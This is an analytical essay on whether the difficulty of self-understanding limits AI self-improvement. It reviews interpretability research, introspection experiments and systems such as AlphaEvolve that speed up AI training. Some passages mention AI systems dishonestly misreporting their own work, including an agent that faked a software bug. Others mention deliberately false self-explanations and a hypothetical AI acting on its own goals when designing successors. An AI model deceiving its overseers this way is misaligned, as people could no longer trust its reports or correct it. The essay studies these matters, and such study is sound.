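Allen and Greaves's complexity brake applies to cancer research as much as to the study of cognition, and they expect it to end eventually. People often confuse it with a stronger claim, that a mind's own workings become harder for it to grasp as the mind grows. Allen and Greaves didn't make this claim. It applies only to minds that study themselves, and such minds could never outgrow the problem. It would be a much bigger obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because each new AI would be more intelligent but would also have more complicated workings to understand.

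The best-known statement of the idea is a joke that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. George Edgin Pugh printed it in a 1977 book and credited his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh, with using it around 1938.

To state Pugh's joke mathematically, let U(c) be the difficulty of the hardest thing that a brain of complexity c can understand, and let R(c) be the difficulty of understanding that brain. The joke is true if U(c) is less than R(c) for every value of c. Knowing that both quantities increase with complexity doesn't tell us whether this is so. If U increases fast enough to overtake R at some level of complexity, brains above that level can understand themselves.

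Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, considered this possibility in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He suggested that our brains might happen to be too weak to understand themselves. A giraffe's brain is obviously too weak, although it probably works on the same principles as ours. Human brains might be slightly below the threshold, or already above it. He saw no need for a fundamental barrier of the kind Gödel found in mathematics, and thought that more intelligent beings might find our minds perfectly clear. If all these brains share the same principles, R hardly changes from giraffes to humans while U increases enormously, so the giraffe example is an argument against the self-understanding version. Kurzweil's point about repetition supports this, since a brain with twice as many copies of the same circuit isn't twice as hard to explain.

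Hofstadter's later book, *I Am a Strange Loop*, sounds more pessimistic. Congdon (2025), in *Book Review I Am a Strange Loop*, quotes his remark that our nature prevents us from *fully* understanding our own nature. That could well be true without mattering much for AI, since engineers build good aircraft without fully understanding turbulence.

Yampolskiy's version of the point is that people have their own source code, DNA, and can't read it. But geneticists have similar trouble reading mouse DNA, so the difficulty doesn't come from studying oneself. Also, DNA guides the growth of the brain, which then learns most of what it knows, so DNA isn't the program a mind runs.

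The science fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a more careful argument in a 2021 essay for The New Yorker, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. His example is *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped how these neurons connect, but they still don't fully understand the worm's nervous system. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and will probably need most of them to make sense of the worm's 302. Chiang thinks this is a bad sign for our chances of understanding ourselves.

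Humans have about 285 million neurons for every worm neuron, but it is hard to know what to conclude from that ratio. Biologists struggle with the worm partly because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how the neurons respond to chemicals that drift between them. Better measurements would help with this, but a bigger brain might not. Chip designers understand processors with billions of transistors reasonably well, because they built them out of repeated modules and kept the plans. The difficulty seems to depend more on how a system came about, and what we can measure, than on how large it is compared with the brain that studies it. This is good support for the brake that Allen and Greaves described, since there are no plans for an evolved brain, but poor support for the idea that self-understanding gets harder with every increase in intelligence.

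### Programs that know their own text

A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows that a computer program can contain a complete description of itself. Part of the appeal of the self-understanding version is the thought that a mind can't, because the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever.

Suppose that g is any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some other data y. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program e which, given y, does exactly what g would do if someone handed it e's own text together with y:

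e(y) = g(e, y).

The proof constructs e as follows:

1. For any program x, let D(x) be the text of a program that takes y and runs x on the pair (x, y). To write D(x), a computer only has to paste the text of x into a template.
2. Let q be the program that takes a pair (x, y) and computes g(D(x), y).
3. Let e be D(q).

By step 1, running e on y means running q on the pair (q, y). By step 2, that gives g(D(q), y), which is g(e, y).

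There is no infinite regress, because q contains instructions for assembling the text of e, not the text itself. If we choose a g that prints the program it receives, e prints itself. We can also choose a g that counts the program's characters or looks for ways to shorten it. In practice, AI agents don't need this trick, because an agent's scaffold is a file it can open.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that a machine can build something more complicated than itself. One might expect each generation to be simpler than its parent, since a machine would need a complete plan of its product as well as the equipment to carry out the plan. Von Neumann imagined a machine M with three parts: a constructor that builds whatever a written description specifies, a copier that duplicates the description, and a controller that runs both and gives the copy to the new machine.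 If M receives a description of itself, it builds another M, complete with the description. If it receives a description of M plus some extra device F, it builds a machine that can do everything M and F can do. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some threshold of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build more complicated ones.

Good's chain of ever-better machines is therefore not absurd, but von Neumann's construction doesn't explain where the description of F comes from. Someone has to invent F, or a random change to the description, which von Neumann compared to a mutation, has to produce it. M would follow a description of a useless F just as accurately, so its success shouldn't count as skill at design.

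Kleene's program has the same limitation, because it can have its own text without understanding any of it. Understanding a program includes being able to predict what a change will do before trying it, and to explain the program in terms simpler than its full text. A company that trains a language model has all the model's weights and still can't do much of this.

Theory does set some limits on understanding. In 1953 the logician Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly answer a given question about what a program computes for every program, unless the answer is always the same. Kleene's theorem also leads to a limit on self-prediction. A program can apply a prediction method to its own text and then output something other than what the method predicts. Any prediction the method finishes making is then wrong, so no method can correctly predict every program that has access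 to the method.

But neither limit gets worse as programs become larger or more intelligent. Rice's theorem applies to other programs as much as to one's own, yet programmers still understand many particular programs. A designer also needs only good reason to believe that its successor will be better, which it can often get by testing. It doesn't need to predict everything the successor will do.

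### Evolution and gradient descent

In his 2011 reply, Kurzweil said that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain performs similar functions. This remark has turned out to be more important than the genome argument. It points to the main reply to Allen and Greaves, and to the self-understanding version, which is that people can build capable systems without understanding them.

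Natural selection produced the human brain from much simpler nervous systems without any understanding. Random changes altered animals' genetic descriptions, as in von Neumann's construction, and animals with useful changes had more offspring. Understanding intelligence therefore isn't necessary for producing it.

The method that companies use to adjust a language model's weights, gradient descent, is also a search without understanding, but a much less random one. For each weight w, the training program calculates how the error L would respond to a tiny change in w, and then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

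w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. A single backward pass through the network gives the program this number for every weight at once, even if there are billions of them. Nobody has to know what any weight contributes to grammar or arithmetic. The program only needs to know which direction is downhill.

So Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that people need a deep understanding of cognition before they can create general software. They could still be right about software far more intelligent than people, since nobody has built any yet. But they expected a theory of cognition to be necessary because programs built without one had stayed narrow, and this is no longer true.

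Chiang considered this reply in his essay. He wrote that people who expect an explosion seem to believe in hidden "intelligence knobs" that can be turned without understanding the system, and he wasn't sure there were many good candidates. Network size and the amount of training data and computing power now look like fairly good ones, but people had to find them and have to pay to turn them. We also can't conclude that a system produced by blind search will be good at finding new knobs.

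The comparison has other problems. Evolution shows that understanding is unnecessary, but it took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to humans, so it doesn't show that progress can be fast. Gradient descent is fast, but it needs an error that a program can calculate. The error in predicting the next word is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to say how far a model is from being a good AI researcher.

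### What remains of the brake

If improvement doesn't require understanding, the self-understanding version of the brake matters only for AIs that try to edit their own weights, and it could slow them severely. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can explain what happens inside neural networks, including their own. An AI that failed these tests completely could still train a successor.

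However, an AI might prefer to wait until it understood what it was building. Training without understanding gives the designer a more capable system but little assurance about what that system will try to do. People have this problem with AI now, and an AI that cared about its own goals would have it with its successors. If it waited, the brake would slow progress because the designer was cautious, not because it couldn't go faster. Chalmers would count this as one of his defeaters.

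The brake Allen and Greaves described may also apply to AI engineering. People who train models may not understand cognition, but they need to understand training, including which architecture changes help, why large runs become unstable, and which results on small models will hold for large ones. This knowledge has become more specialized as the field has grown. If each gain in training methods takes more research than the last, progress slows as the article predicted. AI systems doing this research would face the same growing difficulty, even if they could read every paper.

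## Language models that explain neural networks, their own included

Pugh's joke about the brain compares how much a mind can understand with how hard that mind is to understand. Nobody can measure either quantity for people, but researchers can get much closer with language models. They can record every number inside a network while it runs, ask a model to explain some of them, and check the explanation against the recording. This is the most direct test so far of the self-understanding version of the brake, a version that matters mainly for an AI that edits its own weights.

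### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

In May 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. A neuron here is a unit that computes one number, its activation, for every token (a word or part of a word) that the network reads. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, worked through the neurons one at a time. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the 131st neuron in the fifth layer as an example:

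1. **Explain.** As *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes the set-up, the team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 and recorded the activations. GPT-4 then received the five excerpts on which the neuron fired most strongly. For this neuron, it answered that the neuron responds to citations.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 received the explanation without the recordings and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of some other text. Here it should predict high values for "(Testament of Moses 1:16–17)" and low ones for ordinary prose.
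3. **Score.** The team compared the predicted activations with the real ones, mostly by calculating the correlation between them.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and 0.15 to about 2%.

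The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a later paper that reused the data. A little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the work that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 still gave worse explanations than people did.

The correlation also leaves out what a neuron does to the rest of the network. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe a stricter test that the OpenAI team devised. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far GPT-2's output drifts:

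score = 1 − (drift with simulated activations) / (drift with the neuron's average activation).

An explanation scores 0 if it is no better than replacing the neuron with a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team used it only to check that correlation was a reasonable substitute.

Even the highest scores were too generous. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) re-examined 300 of the top-scoring explanations. Only 64% of the cases that an explanation picked out activated the neuron, and the explanations covered only half of the cases that did. The combined measure, called F1, was 0.56 out of 1. Among these explanations, GPT-4's original scores had almost no correlation with quality (−0.1), though that is less surprising given that all 300 had high scores.

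The original score used only ten excerpts, five with strong activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "Paris" and GPT-4 explains it as responding to capital cities. The five strong excerpts all mention Paris, and the five random ones probably mention no capital, so the explanation gets an excellent score despite being wrong about Rome and Tokyo.

### What happened when either model grew

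Bills and colleagues also found that scores rose slowly when a more capable model wrote the explanations, but "plummeted," in Atkinson and Feucht's word, when the model being explained was larger. OpenAI suggested that the drop occurred because later layers are harder to explain, and scores also fell with depth within GPT-2.

In the terms of Pugh's joke, networks in 2023 were growing more complex faster than they were getting better at explaining one another. Atkinson and Feucht put GPT-2 XL at 1.5 billion parameters and repeat an outside estimate of about 1.75 trillion for GPT-4. If that estimate is right, even a network more than a thousand times larger than its subject could explain only a small fraction of the subject's neurons well. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4 could explain its own neurons.

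But part of the difficulty was the choice of what to explain. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. The team therefore tried explaining *directions*, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. They started with a random direction, had the models explain it, adjusted the weights so that the direction matched its explanation better, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the directions they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons.

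The same explaining process did almost five times as well when given better units to explain. This is some evidence against the idea that networks were simply too complicated for the explainer. However, the procedure for finding these units searches for directions that are easy to explain, so the network may not rely on them, and they may not fully describe the layer.

When the results came out, commenters in the LessWrong forum thread *New OpenAI Paper* disagreed about where the trends led. One guessed that GPT-6 would be able to explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5. Another doubted that any model could do this, given polysemantic neurons. A third questioned whether the explainer must always be larger than the model it explains, arguing that a bigger network has more parts but each part isn't obviously harder to explain, so a model above some fixed level of ability might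 be able to explain networks of any size.

This matters a lot for the brake. If growth only adds parts, the work grows in proportion to the network, and a company can handle it by running more copies of the explainer. More copies won't help if growth also makes each part harder to explain. OpenAI's falling scores suggest that single neurons did become harder to explain, but the experiment with directions suggests that better units might undo some of this. GPT-6 now exists, but there seems to be no public test of the guess.

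### Cheaper explanations and research agents

Since 2023, researchers have mostly moved from studying neurons to studying features, which they find with a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Ideally, each feature has one meaning.

Explaining millions of features one by one required a cheaper way to score the explanations. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, shows a model examples with certain words marked. Some examples are marked incorrectly, and the model has to identify the ones in which the marked words activated the feature. The examples come from the whole range of activation strengths, which fixes the worst weakness of the 2023 scores. Weaker, faster models can do this task reliably. EleutherAI put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features at between $1,300 and $8,500,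 compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

That makes explanations 20 to 150 times cheaper, but a feature's description still usually covers only what text activates it, not what the feature does in the network.

Agents can go further by testing their own explanations. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that studies image-recognition networks, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built around a version of GPT-4. MAIA guesses what a neuron responds to, generates or edits images to test the guess, looks at the activations and designs another experiment. The researchers also built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to the ones an older automatic method produced, and slightly preferred them to the ones people wrote using the same tools. In another test, MAIA picked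 out neurons that recognized one breed of dog whatever the background, and a classifier that used only those neurons beat one that used all the neurons.

In another case from the class notes, Chandan Singh and colleagues had GPT-3 summarize the phrases that most activated features of BERT, an older language model. Its explanations also scored higher than human ones on the researchers' own measure, although they got worse in later layers, as GPT-4's had. These experiments differ too much to form a trend, and artificial neurons are presumably easier to explain than real ones. But they do show that automatic explanations need not remain worse than human ones.

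More recent systems split the work among several agents. In *NeuronScope* (2026), one agent proposes broad explanations of a neuron, a second breaks them into simple parts, a third groups the parts into separate meanings, and a fourth keeps revising each description based on how the neuron responds. When a neuron has several meanings, the system can describe each one instead of giving a single vague description.

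In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that automated pipelines now explain whole circuits, which are groups of features that together carry out a computation. They still want people to set the goals, audit samples of the output and draw the conclusions. They also worry about a kind of recursive self-improvement in which a company uses automated interpretability to improve its models, then uses the improved models to do the interpretability. Errors could reinforce themselves as the loop repeats, and interpretability scores could max out with no real gain in understanding.

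### How much of a model researchers can trace

Nobody has a good estimate of how much of a leading model's behavior current methods can explain. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow. Drawing on a 2025 assessment by the interpretability researcher Leo Gao, they say that current tools fall far short of a complete account. Detailed analysis of the largest models takes a lot of resources and is sometimes infeasible, and the most thorough results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. Barez and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating interpretability claims because the field has no standard one.

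Even a partial understanding of a model can be useful for changing it. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method for removing a subject, such as biological toxins, from a model's knowledge. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features related to the subject, finds the weights that produce those features, and reverses the features' contribution to those weights. The edited model's accuracy on the subject falls to near chance, but it keeps its general abilities. Another method, ROME, replaces individual facts.

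Engineers can therefore already edit weights on purpose, as an AI would have to do to redesign itself this way. But deleting a subject or changing a fact takes much less understanding than making a model reason better. To improve a model's reasoning by hand, someone would need to know what the better circuit looks like, and a description of the existing one doesn't show that.

### Do models explain themselves better than others do?

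An AI might have an advantage in studying itself. If its internal states feed directly into what it writes, it could have information about itself that an outside observer would have to infer. Researchers call this the privileged access hypothesis.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether language models can learn to explain their own internals through fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a small set of examples. The researchers used existing interpretability methods to produce correct answers to three kinds of question about a model: what a feature represents, how changing an internal activation would affect the output, and which parts of the input mattered. They then trained that model and others to give these answers, and compared how well it explained itself with how well the others explained it.

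Models explained themselves better than outside models did on all three, generally even when the outside model was much more capable. An outside model's success also depended on how similar it was to the model it was explaining. Self-explanation needed little data, matching a simple baseline method with 0.8% of the training examples.

This is close to the opposite of what the self-understanding version suggests, since models did better when they shared the workings of the network they studied. However, the ability was often missing until the researchers trained it, and training changes the model, so strictly speaking each model was explaining an earlier version of itself. The correct answers used in training also came from existing interpretability methods, so a model trained this way learns to reproduce their results with less computation and presumably inherits their blind spots.

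*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations of its own answers, given without special training, help predict what the model will do. One model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, from a different family, uses that explanation to predict the first model's behavior. The researchers then replace the explanation with one from a third model that gave the same answer, and check whether the prediction gets worse.

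The advantage appeared in every family of models tested. Some of it could come from the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which an outsider doesn't see. But it also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, the only ones in the study that don't reason this way. So the explanations contained something true about the model that gave them.

A model that can predict its own behavior may still not know the mechanism behind it, just as people can often say what they would do without knowing how their neurons produce the decision. Barez and colleagues list several ways self-explanations go wrong. A model can give a fluent reason that had nothing to do with its answer, express high confidence in a wrong account, or change its explanation when someone rephrases the question. It might also misreport on purpose. They think self-reports are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but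 too weak to rely on without independent checks.

### What a model can report about its own thinking

The best evidence so far on what models can report comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that a model could put into words. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

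At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, h, for every token. The researchers calculated how a small change to h at layer ℓ would alter the final layer, both at that token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the model's output table gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. A high score means that, in a typical context, the activation makes the model more likely to output that word at some point. Averaging over prompts filters out effects specific to one of them. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens and the part of the activations it picks out the J-space.

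When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the answer. Replacing it with "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". This intervention is better evidence than a self-report alone because it shows that the internal state causes the report.

To test whether reports depend specifically on the J-space, the researchers split the model's internal representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. When they replaced that part with another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the outside part had the same result in only 5% of trials, and that effect disappeared when they kept the new concept from entering the J-space by another route.

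Researchers tested introspection by telling a model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asking what it noticed. When they injected the activation pattern for "lightning", it reported lightning. Across many concepts, it named the injected one in most trials.

The J-space also affects reasoning that the model never writes down. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model represents "spider" internally before answering 8. Replacing that "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in both Sonnet and Opus. When the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether, the model stayed fluent and could still classify text, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero.

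Most of the network's activity lies outside the J-space, which holds around 25 active word patterns at a time and never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. That percentage is only a rough guide to how much the model knows about itself, because variance is a crude measure of computation and the lens probably misses some reportable content. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, and finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, possibly because the method fails there. The researchers can't make sense of some of what it does find.

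One of their experiments shows a more basic limit. They gave the model text with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines in roughly the right places, but no number appeared in the J-space. When they asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared there. Editing those numbers changed the answer to 65, but the same kind of edit had no effect on where the model broke its lines. So the process that produced the answer was separate from the one that placed the line breaks, and the answer could be accurate without describing how the model places them.

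The second process is the one that matters for self-redesign. A model that can report thinking of a spider has some information about the contents of its reasoning, but that information doesn't show which weights produced the thought or how to change them.

Even so, the findings led to a new way of training models. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if silent thinking uses the same states as speech, they could change what a model thinks by changing what it would say if interrupted. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give reflections based on ethical principles when interrupted mid-task, then tested it without interruptions. On a set of cases in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its work, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the patterns for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22. Understanding part of a model helped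 to improve it here, although people had the idea and the gain was in honesty, not capability.

### Whether explainers are catching up

OpenAI's 2023 experiment scored how well one language model could explain another. Scores rose slowly as the explaining model improved and fell steeply as the model being explained grew, with the other model held fixed in each case. The self-understanding version of the brake is the claim that a model's score at explaining itself falls with each generation.

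Self-explanation improves across generations if models get better at explaining faster than they get harder to explain. If each new generation scored 0.05 higher as an explainer but 0.10 lower as a subject, self-explanation would get steadily worse. The 2023 trends look more like this case. But they come from short descriptions of single neurons, which turned out to be poor units of analysis, and from a score that favored overly broad explanations.

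No one seems to have published measurements of S(m, m) over several generations of models. The newer experiments can't substitute for them because each measures something different: how well an explanation identifies the right examples, how much it helps another model's predictions, or how often a swapped concept changes an answer. The self-explanation studies show that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, but not whether that advantage grows or shrinks as they become more capable. Barez and colleagues' view that interpretability is falling behind is an informed judgment about the whole field, not the result of such a measurement.

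Anthropic's work comes closest to showing a trend. Larger Claude models were generally better at holding a concept in the J-space when asked, and swaps in multi-step questions worked more often in Sonnet and Opus than in Haiku. This is mild evidence against the idea that a mind becomes less able to observe itself as it grows. However, it covers only three sizes of one company's model, and a failed swap may only mean that the researchers' lens fits the smaller model less well.

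Allen and Greaves's complexity brake is about the effort that each new piece of understanding takes. By EleutherAI's figures, the cost of describing a feature has fallen from about 13 cents to less than one cent. But nobody seems to have measured how much research effort it takes to explain a given share of a model's behavior, or whether that effort grows faster than the model does. Someone could measure the self-explanation trend directly by having several generations of models explain both themselves and their predecessors, and scoring all the explanations with one method that tests them by changing the network.

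## Systems that speed up their own training: AlphaEvolve and its successors

An AI that can't explain its own neurons may still be able to speed up the code that trains its successor, if it can try changes and measure the results. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini language models to improve computer programs, and it has improved part of the code that trains Gemini.

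### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that needs a person only at the start:

1. An engineer writes a working first version of a program and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. This version can be crude. The engineer also writes an evaluation function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to be the parent, and a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt together with their scores.
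3. Gemini replies with an edit, in the form of lines to find and lines to replace them with.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluation function on the resulting program. It can begin with small, easy tests and drop a candidate that fails them, which saves computing time.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database keeps a varied pool of programs as well as the best one so far, because a program with a slightly lower score may contain an idea that leads to better programs later. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluation function determining which programs survive.

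Gemini's edits are educated guesses, unlike the random mutations in nature. In an example that Novikov and colleagues use to illustrate the prompts, Gemini tries to improve an image classifier by adding layers to the network and swapping the training algorithm for a variant that usually works better, as a competent engineer might. Many of its guesses are wrong, but AlphaEvolve doesn't build on edits that score badly.

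Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts of the system removed. In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), it did clearly worse with only a small Gemini model than with a small and a large one together. It also did worse when it kept editing the original program instead of building on earlier successes. FunSearch, the 2023 system that AlphaEvolve grew out of, hadn't benefited from larger models at all. So AlphaEvolve can make use of a more capable model, although this experiment concerned a mathematical problem, not the training of Gemini.

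AlphaEvolve isn't specialized for AI research. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. This result is separate from the improvement to Gemini's training, which also concerns matrices but came from a more mundane change.

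### How a 23% gain became 1%

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying big matrices. A kernel is a small, heavily tuned program that carries out one such operation on a chip. It cuts each multiplication into tiles, whose size determines how much time the chip spends calculating and how much moving data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and what else is running. Engineers either searched again for good tile sizes whenever the shapes changed or wrote a rule of thumb by hand.

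AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule of thumb for choosing the tiles, and each candidate was scored by the kernel's actual running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The engineers collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the other half to test the result. Changing the tiles doesn't change the mathematics, so a candidate couldn't gain speed by computing a wrong answer.

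The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one Google's experts had designed, and cut the total training time of Gemini by 1%. The gain shrank because the kernel accounts for only a small part of the training time. If the kernel takes a share p of that time and becomes s times as fast, the share of total time saved is

p × (1 − 1/s).

With s = 1.23, the bracket is about 0.187. For the saving to come to 1%, p has to be about 5%. So out of every 1,000 hours of training, the kernel took about 53. It now takes about 43, and the other 947 hours haven't changed. (If 23% means that the running time fell by 23%, p is slightly over 4%.)

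The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole program when only part of it gets faster. By speeding up the kernel, AlphaEvolve could have cut training time by at most 5%, even if the new kernel had taken no time at all.

Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. A single saving lets Google train a model with about 1% more computation for the same money, which would hardly make the model better at finding the next improvement. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate and say that each cycle, in which one version of AlphaEvolve improves the next, takes months.

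Google may have gained more from saving its engineers' time, which they can spend on other work. Novikov and colleagues say that tuning the kernel used to take several months of dedicated work and now takes days of automated experiments. The accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the tuning used to take weeks.

### What Google has reported since

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers now regularly use the system to design the next generation of TPUs. One of its circuit designs, which the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called counterintuitive, went into the chip. AlphaEvolve also took two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a chip's fast memory.

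Google now offers AlphaEvolve to other companies. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest networks, similar in design to a language model, and to improve the network's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used it to make its models of the forces between atoms train and run roughly four times as fast.

These gains are far larger than 1%, but that doesn't mean AlphaEvolve had improved, because other companies may have started from less efficient code. Google has many specialists who spend their careers on this kind of code. These figures all come from Google or its customers, who have little reason to publicize the problems on which AlphaEvolve found nothing. About two weeks before Google's update, METR (2026) listed AlphaEvolve's kernel speed-ups as anecdotes about what AI agents contribute to AI research, separately from benchmarks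 and measurements of how much AI speeds people up.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which makes it easier to compare models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company reports these results:

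- In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average.
- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.
- A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

All three numbers compare the finished code with the code that Anthropic supplied. A 52-fold speed-up of a whole program is hard to achieve, because leaving unchanged any part that took more than 2% of the original time would make it impossible. Claude must have sped up nearly everything, which suggests that the original code was slow nearly everywhere. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. Gemini's kernel left much less room, since making it 52 times as fast would have cut Gemini's training time by only about 5%.

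Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative than the absolute numbers. Opus 4 achieved about 1.6 doublings of speed and Mythos Preview about 5.7, compared with 2 for the human researcher. Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work. That seems fair when Claude is compared with a person who has one working day, but the test doesn't show what an expert could do in a month.

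Under the stronger form of Walsh's objection, skill at improving AI should lag behind skill at other tasks. There is no sign of a lag in this part of the work, though the reason may be heavy training on code rather than general capability.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Speeding up code, as in Anthropic's test, needn't change what the trained model learns. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, let an agent change the learning itself in autoresearch, a project he released in March 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, the agent worked on a training program of 630 lines. The agent edits the program, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks whether the result has improved, and keeps or discards the edit (Karpathy, 2026).

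In about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) gives two examples of what it found. The attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier in the text, lacked a scaling factor, and one set of weights lacked regularization, a standard way to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. These seem more like oversights than new ideas, but Karpathy, an expert, had missed them when he tuned the model himself.

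Karpathy could check the result against the public leaderboard of his language-model project *nanochat*, which tracks the time needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2. The best time was 3.04 hours at the end of January 2026 and 2.76 hours a week later. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent's changes cut the best time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. The agent had found these changes on a 12-layer network, and they also worked on the leaderboard's 24-layer network. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* gives a time of 1.65 hours after a further round.

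The agent's first round gave about the same percentage gain as the leaderboard's first week, when Karpathy made the changes himself and there were probably more improvements left to find. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each one saved about 0.6%. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the same method overnight on a model trained on his company's data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments, but his test had no public benchmark for comparison.

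Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, techniques that companies have used for years to search automatically for better network designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. A fair test would give both methods the same computing budget and the same starting program. AlphaEvolve's results with a smaller model suggest that the quality of the proposed changes matters.

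The agent in autoresearch was not improving itself, since, as Kahn points out, it was tuning a much smaller and simpler model than the one that ran it. AlphaEvolve comes closer to a self-improvement loop, because Gemini helped make the training of later Gemini models cheaper. But in both cases the method of searching for improvements stayed the same while the product got better. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of such systems in general in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, and they and others have built agents that rewrite their own code.

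### Improvement by trial and scoring

In all three cases the AI found improvements by making a change, measuring the result and keeping what worked. Nobody had to have a theory of why the change would help. The clearest example is a rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centers, where a scheduler has to decide which machine should run each job. Suppose that a job would use a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

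−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler favors the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of each on machine A, the score is −3. If it would take 20% of the free processing power and 80% of the free memory on machine B, the score is −5.25, so the job goes to A. That makes sense, because B would end up with plenty of processing power that no job could use for lack of memory. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity of all Google's data centers, compared with the rule it replaced.

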